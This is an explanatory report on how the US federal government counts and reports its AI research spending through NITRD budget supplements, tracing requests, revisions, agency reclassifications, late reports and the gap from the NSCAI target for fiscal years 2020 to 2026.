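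This may reflect a change of administration more than a change in research. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2023) describes the 2019 strategies as still broadly valid, and the 2024 report points to continuity across administrations. Without spending figures for each strategy, it is unclear whether funding changed along with the wording.

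The method improved only a little in the 2024 report, which names its 12 writers, links to many of the programmes it describes and says that it is not exhaustive. It is still a self-assessment, because 11 of the 12 writers worked for agencies whose projects it covers. The report covers four years but puts most emphasis on work done after the 2023 plan came out that May. As a result, some entries describe what a new programme will do rather than its results, which it was too early to report.

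The National Science and Technology Council promised to update the report periodically but set no date, and the 2024 edition appears to be the latest. A third edition would probably need to measure progress against different criteria, because President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025 and his administration has been preparing a replacement for the 2023 plan.

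## How much does the government report spending on AI research, and how is it counted?

According to the latest official count, the federal government spent $3.9 billion on AI research in fiscal year 2024 and an estimated $4.2 billion in 2025. The President requested $2.8 billion for 2026. The figures come from NITRD's budget supplement, an annual report to Congress on what each agency spends on computing research. They show roughly how large the effort is and which agencies pay for it, but they don't reliably measure growth because agencies keep changing what they count as AI.

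Despite its name, the supplement asks for no money. Federal Budget IQ, a website that tracks federal spending, calls it "an analytical exercise".

### Core AI and AI crosscut

The count began with the budget request for fiscal year 2020, after Executive Order 13859 directed agencies to report their AI research spending. NITRD (2019) added a category for AI, agreed a new reporting method with the agencies, and warned that the result was not comparable with any earlier figure. The first count came to $973.5 million. The 2016 national plan gave $1.1 billion for 2015, but the difference between the two figures doesn't show that spending fell.

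NITRD sorts computing research into subject categories called Program Component Areas. It had 11 in 2019 and now has 12, after adding one for electronics. An agency puts each programme in the category that fits its main purpose and reports the whole budget there. Money in the AI category is called core AI. For programmes in the other categories, the agency also reports the portion that supports AI, and these portions make up the AI crosscut. The total for AI is core plus crosscut.

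NITRD's examples show where it draws the line:

| Subject | Core AI | Other categories (any AI portion is crosscut) |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | General methods for machine vision | Robots, even if they use machine vision |
| Data | Research that is mainly machine learning | Wider systems for managing and analysing data |
| Security | Weaknesses unique to AI, such as exploitable flaws in a system's goals | AI that supports cybersecurity research |
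| Language | Algorithms for computational linguistics | Human-machine interaction with some language processing |
| Brain-inspired hardware | Chips optimised for neural networks | General research on such hardware |

The next table applies the method to fiscal year 2024, using the final figures (in millions of dollars) from NITRD's *Supplement to the President's FY 2026 Budget Request* (2026).

| Program Component Area | Total | Counted as AI |
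|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 2,237.0 | 2,237.0 |
| Large-scale data management and analysis | 1,937.0 | 690.3 |
| High-capability computing infrastructure and applications | 1,897.4 | 204.7 |
| Electronics | 888.3 | 3.9 |
| Communication networks | 877.0 | 82.0 |
| Cybersecurity and privacy | 745.9 | 151.1 |
| Human interaction with computers | 700.3 | 219.7 |
| Research enabling high-capability computing | 548.8 | 103.5 |
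| Robotics and autonomous systems | 500.2 | 50.4 |
| Software productivity and quality | 356.9 | 85.1 |
| Education and workforce | 313.5 | 51.1 |
| Networked physical systems | 215.9 | 32.5 |
| **All computing research** | **11,218.1** | **3,911.3** |

The crosscut was $1,674.3 million, or 43% of the AI total. It is less certain than the rest of the count because it depends on each agency's estimate of how much of a broader programme is about AI.

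### Requests and later figures

Each supplement covers three fiscal years, so a given year normally appears in three supplements. The first gives the amount the President requested from Congress. The second gives an "enacted" or "estimated" figure based on what Congress appropriated. The third gives the "actual" figure, which NITRD defines as final budget authority. Budget authority is legal permission to commit money, so even the actual figure doesn't measure cash paid out.

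This table compares each year's request with a later figure, in millions of dollars. Most of the later figures include supplemental funding, which Congress provides outside the regular annual spending bills.

| Fiscal year | Agencies covered | Requested | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Civilian | 973.5 | about 1,118 (enacted) |
| 2021 | Civilian | 1,502.5 | 1,778.9 (actual) |
| 2022 | Civilian | about 1,700 | 1,730.4 (enacted) |
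| 2023 | Civilian and defence | 2,647.3 | 3,206.6 (actual) |
| 2024 | Civilian and defence | 3,085.8 | 3,911.3 (actual) |
| 2025 | Civilian and defence | 3,316.1 | 4,191.3 (estimated) |
| 2026 | Civilian and defence | 2,822.8 | none yet |

NITRD's *AI R&D Investments Dashboard* implies the 2020 enacted figure by describing the 2021 request as 34.4% above it. The 2022 request is the rounded figure FedScoop reported.

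The request jumped between 2022 and 2023 mostly because the totals began to include Defense Department spending. In 2019 the department's AI figures, including DARPA's, were "not publicly available". NITRD (2022) first included them in its supplement for fiscal year 2023, published on 29 November 2022. Defense made up $803.1 million of the 2023 request. The civilian part was $1,844.2 million, only modestly above the year before.

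NITRD also filled in defence figures for 2021 and 2022, so a series that includes defence can start in 2021. The 2021 total may be incomplete, though, because it lists zero for the Army, compared with $75.3 million in 2022.

The introduction to NITRD's online dashboard still describes the figures as "nondefense investments", but the 2025 total of $3,316.1 million in the table below it includes spending by DARPA and the armed services. Anyone who relies on the introduction will overstate civilian AI research spending by hundreds of millions of dollars.

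### How large was the cut proposed for 2026?

The 2026 request was a third below the 2025 estimate, a difference of $1,368.5 million. NITRD gives two main reasons for the reductions across nearly all its categories. One is that actual spending in high-priority areas tends to exceed requests, because agencies receive and fund more proposals than they planned. The other is that agencies were looking for savings and aligning their spending with national priorities.

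The first reason has some support, because the later figure in the table is 15% to 27% above the request in every year except 2022, when the two were about equal. If 2026 spending exceeded the request by as much as in the previous three years (21% to 27%), it would be $3.4 billion to $3.6 billion, still 15% to 18% below the 2025 estimate. The usual gap between requests and spending therefore accounts for only about half of the difference between the 2025 estimate and the 2026 request.

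Comparing one request with another avoids the problem. President Trump requested $2,822.8 million for 2026, 15% less than the $3,316.1 million in President Biden's last request, for 2025.

The combined decrease in requested AI funding for the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the NSF is larger than the overall decrease. NIH's request fell by a third, from $1,117.0 million to $748.2 million, and the NSF's fell by a quarter, from $690.5 million to $516.7 million. The Department of Energy's request, excluding its nuclear weapons agency, rose by about half, to $448.6 million. Some of that increase may come from the department counting more of its work as AI, since it also revised its figures for earlier years upwards.

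### Why did the figure for 2024 grow by $900 million?

In November 2024, after fiscal year 2024 had ended, the National Science and Technology Council put that year's AI research at $2,977.5 million, plus $35.7 million in supplemental funding. Eighteen months later the "actual" figure was $3,911.3 million, or 30% more. NITRD gives no reconciliation, but the agency tables show where the increase arose (in millions of dollars, with supplemental funding included):

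| Agency | November 2024 | May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | 602.6 | 824.9 | +222.3 |
| Department of Energy, without its nuclear weapons agency | 193.4 | 407.5 | +214.1 |
| NIH | 1,060.2 | 1,270.1 | +209.9 |
| Defense Department, without DARPA | 388.6 | 483.3 | +94.7 |
| Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) | 50.6 | 135.6 | +85.0 |
| All others | 717.8 | 789.9 | +72.1 |
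| **Total** | **3,013.2** | **3,911.3** | **+898.1** |

Some of this increase was probably additional spending. The NSF's figure for all computing research in 2024 rose by $248.7 million between the two supplements, which would fit NITRD's point about agencies funding more proposals than planned. But the government-wide figure for computing research, which includes AI, rose by only $666 million, less than the AI figure did. Agencies were therefore probably also relabelling as AI some work they had already reported under another heading.

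NIH is the clearest case. Its core AI figure barely moved, and its total for large-scale data research rose by about 1%. What changed was the share of that data research it counted as AI:

- 17.8% in the supplement of November 2022;
- 30.5% in the supplement of November 2024;
- 40.3% in the supplement of May 2026.

Within each supplement, the share is the same for all three years, including the year for which funding had only been requested. This suggests that NIH applies a single estimated percentage to the whole category rather than adding up AI projects each year. The last change in the percentage alone added about $130 million to the 2024 figure.

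At the old percentage, NIH's AI request for 2026 would have been almost $80 million lower, so the 15% fall in requests probably understates the cut.

The Department of Energy has changed how it counts supercomputers. In the 2022 supplement, it counted $43.6 million of computing infrastructure as AI for that year. In November 2024 it counted none for 2024, but in May 2026 it counted $51.2 million for the same year. ARPA-H, a young agency that funds high-risk medical research, first reported all its computing funding as core AI. Its core figure later fell from $50.6 million to $27.2 million, while $108.4 million appeared in its crosscut.

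The November 2024 supplement lists $47.5 million in supplemental AI funding for the Food and Drug Administration for 2023 and $4.9 million for 2024. The May 2026 supplement lists the same two amounts for 2024 and 2025, so one of the documents presumably has the wrong years.

Earlier figures were also revised upward. With supplemental funding included, the 2022 figure rose 14% between the enacted and actual stages, and the 2023 figure rose 7%, according to the supplements and an earlier version of NITRD's dashboard. The $4.2 billion estimate for 2025 could easily change too.

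### What the count leaves out

The supplement covers only unclassified research. The National Security Agency and IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies, are listed as NITRD participants, but neither has a budget line. The count is also limited to research and development. An agency that buys a finished AI product for its ordinary work has no reason to report the cost here, so the totals don't measure all government spending on AI.

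Agencies report spending by Program Component Area rather than by the strategies in the national AI research plan, so there is no official figure for federal spending on AI safety research. NITRD's 2026 supplement lists "security and resilience of AI systems" as one of six focus areas within core AI, and this area includes research on making systems easier to interpret and control. The supplement doesn't specify how much of the $1,834.0 million requested for core AI would go to that area.

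The closest thing to a figure for AI safety spending is in the notes explaining large changes in an agency's budget. For 2025 the nuclear weapons agency requested $30 million more to start building computing facilities for testing AI systems for dangerous uses. DARPA's AI budget was to fall by $32.8 million as five programmes ended, including Assured Autonomy and its work on defending AI against deception. The notes give only changes, not totals, and the National Science and Technology Council didn't split DARPA's decrease between the five programmes.

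### Late reports and the missing institutes table

By law, the Interagency Committee must report to Congress within 90 days of the President's annual budget request. The President sent the 2026 budget to Congress on 2 May 2025, so the report was due on 31 July. The supplement that serves as this report is dated May 2026, about nine months late and seven months into the fiscal year it covers.

Earlier editions came out sooner, but still too late to be of much use for that year's budget. NITRD published the 2022 supplement on 3 December 2021 and the 2023 and 2025 editions in November, all about two months after the fiscal year had begun.

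The U.S. Code also requires the report to break down spending and describe the National AI Research Institutes. These are research centres led by the NSF and partly funded by other agencies. One of them develops trustworthy AI for forecasting weather and ocean conditions.

Starting with the 2022 edition, NITRD reported the institutes' funding separately. It rose from $96.2 million in 2021 to $118.5 million in 2023, then fell to $69.0 million in Congress's 2024 appropriations. For 2025 the President requested $72.3 million, which the National Science and Technology Council presented as a 4.8% increase. That is correct relative to the enacted 2024 figure, but the amount was 34% below the previous year's request of $110.1 million. The council used the previous year's request as its baseline for AI research as a whole.

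The 2026 supplement has no institutes table. NITRD calls the institutes an important investment and refers readers to an NSF web page. Congress therefore can't tell from the report whether the NSF's proposed cuts included the institutes.

### The 2021 target

The National Security Commission on AI set a target of $32 billion for fiscal year 2026. The target assumed annual doubling, which required $8 billion in 2024 and $16 billion in 2025. The government reported $3.9 billion and $4.2 billion for those years, including defence. The 2026 request was about 9% of the target, or 7% counting only civilian agencies.

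Counting classified research would narrow the gap by an unknown amount. Agencies have probably narrowed it already by counting more of their existing work as AI, which accounts for part of the reported growth in spending since 2021.

Actual spending in 2026 will probably be higher than the request, because Congress rejected the President's deep cuts. There is no sign yet of an official count of the AI research money Congress appropriated for 2026, or of a government-wide total for 2027. The only figures available for 2027 are for individual items, such as the request for NIST's AI measurement and standards work.
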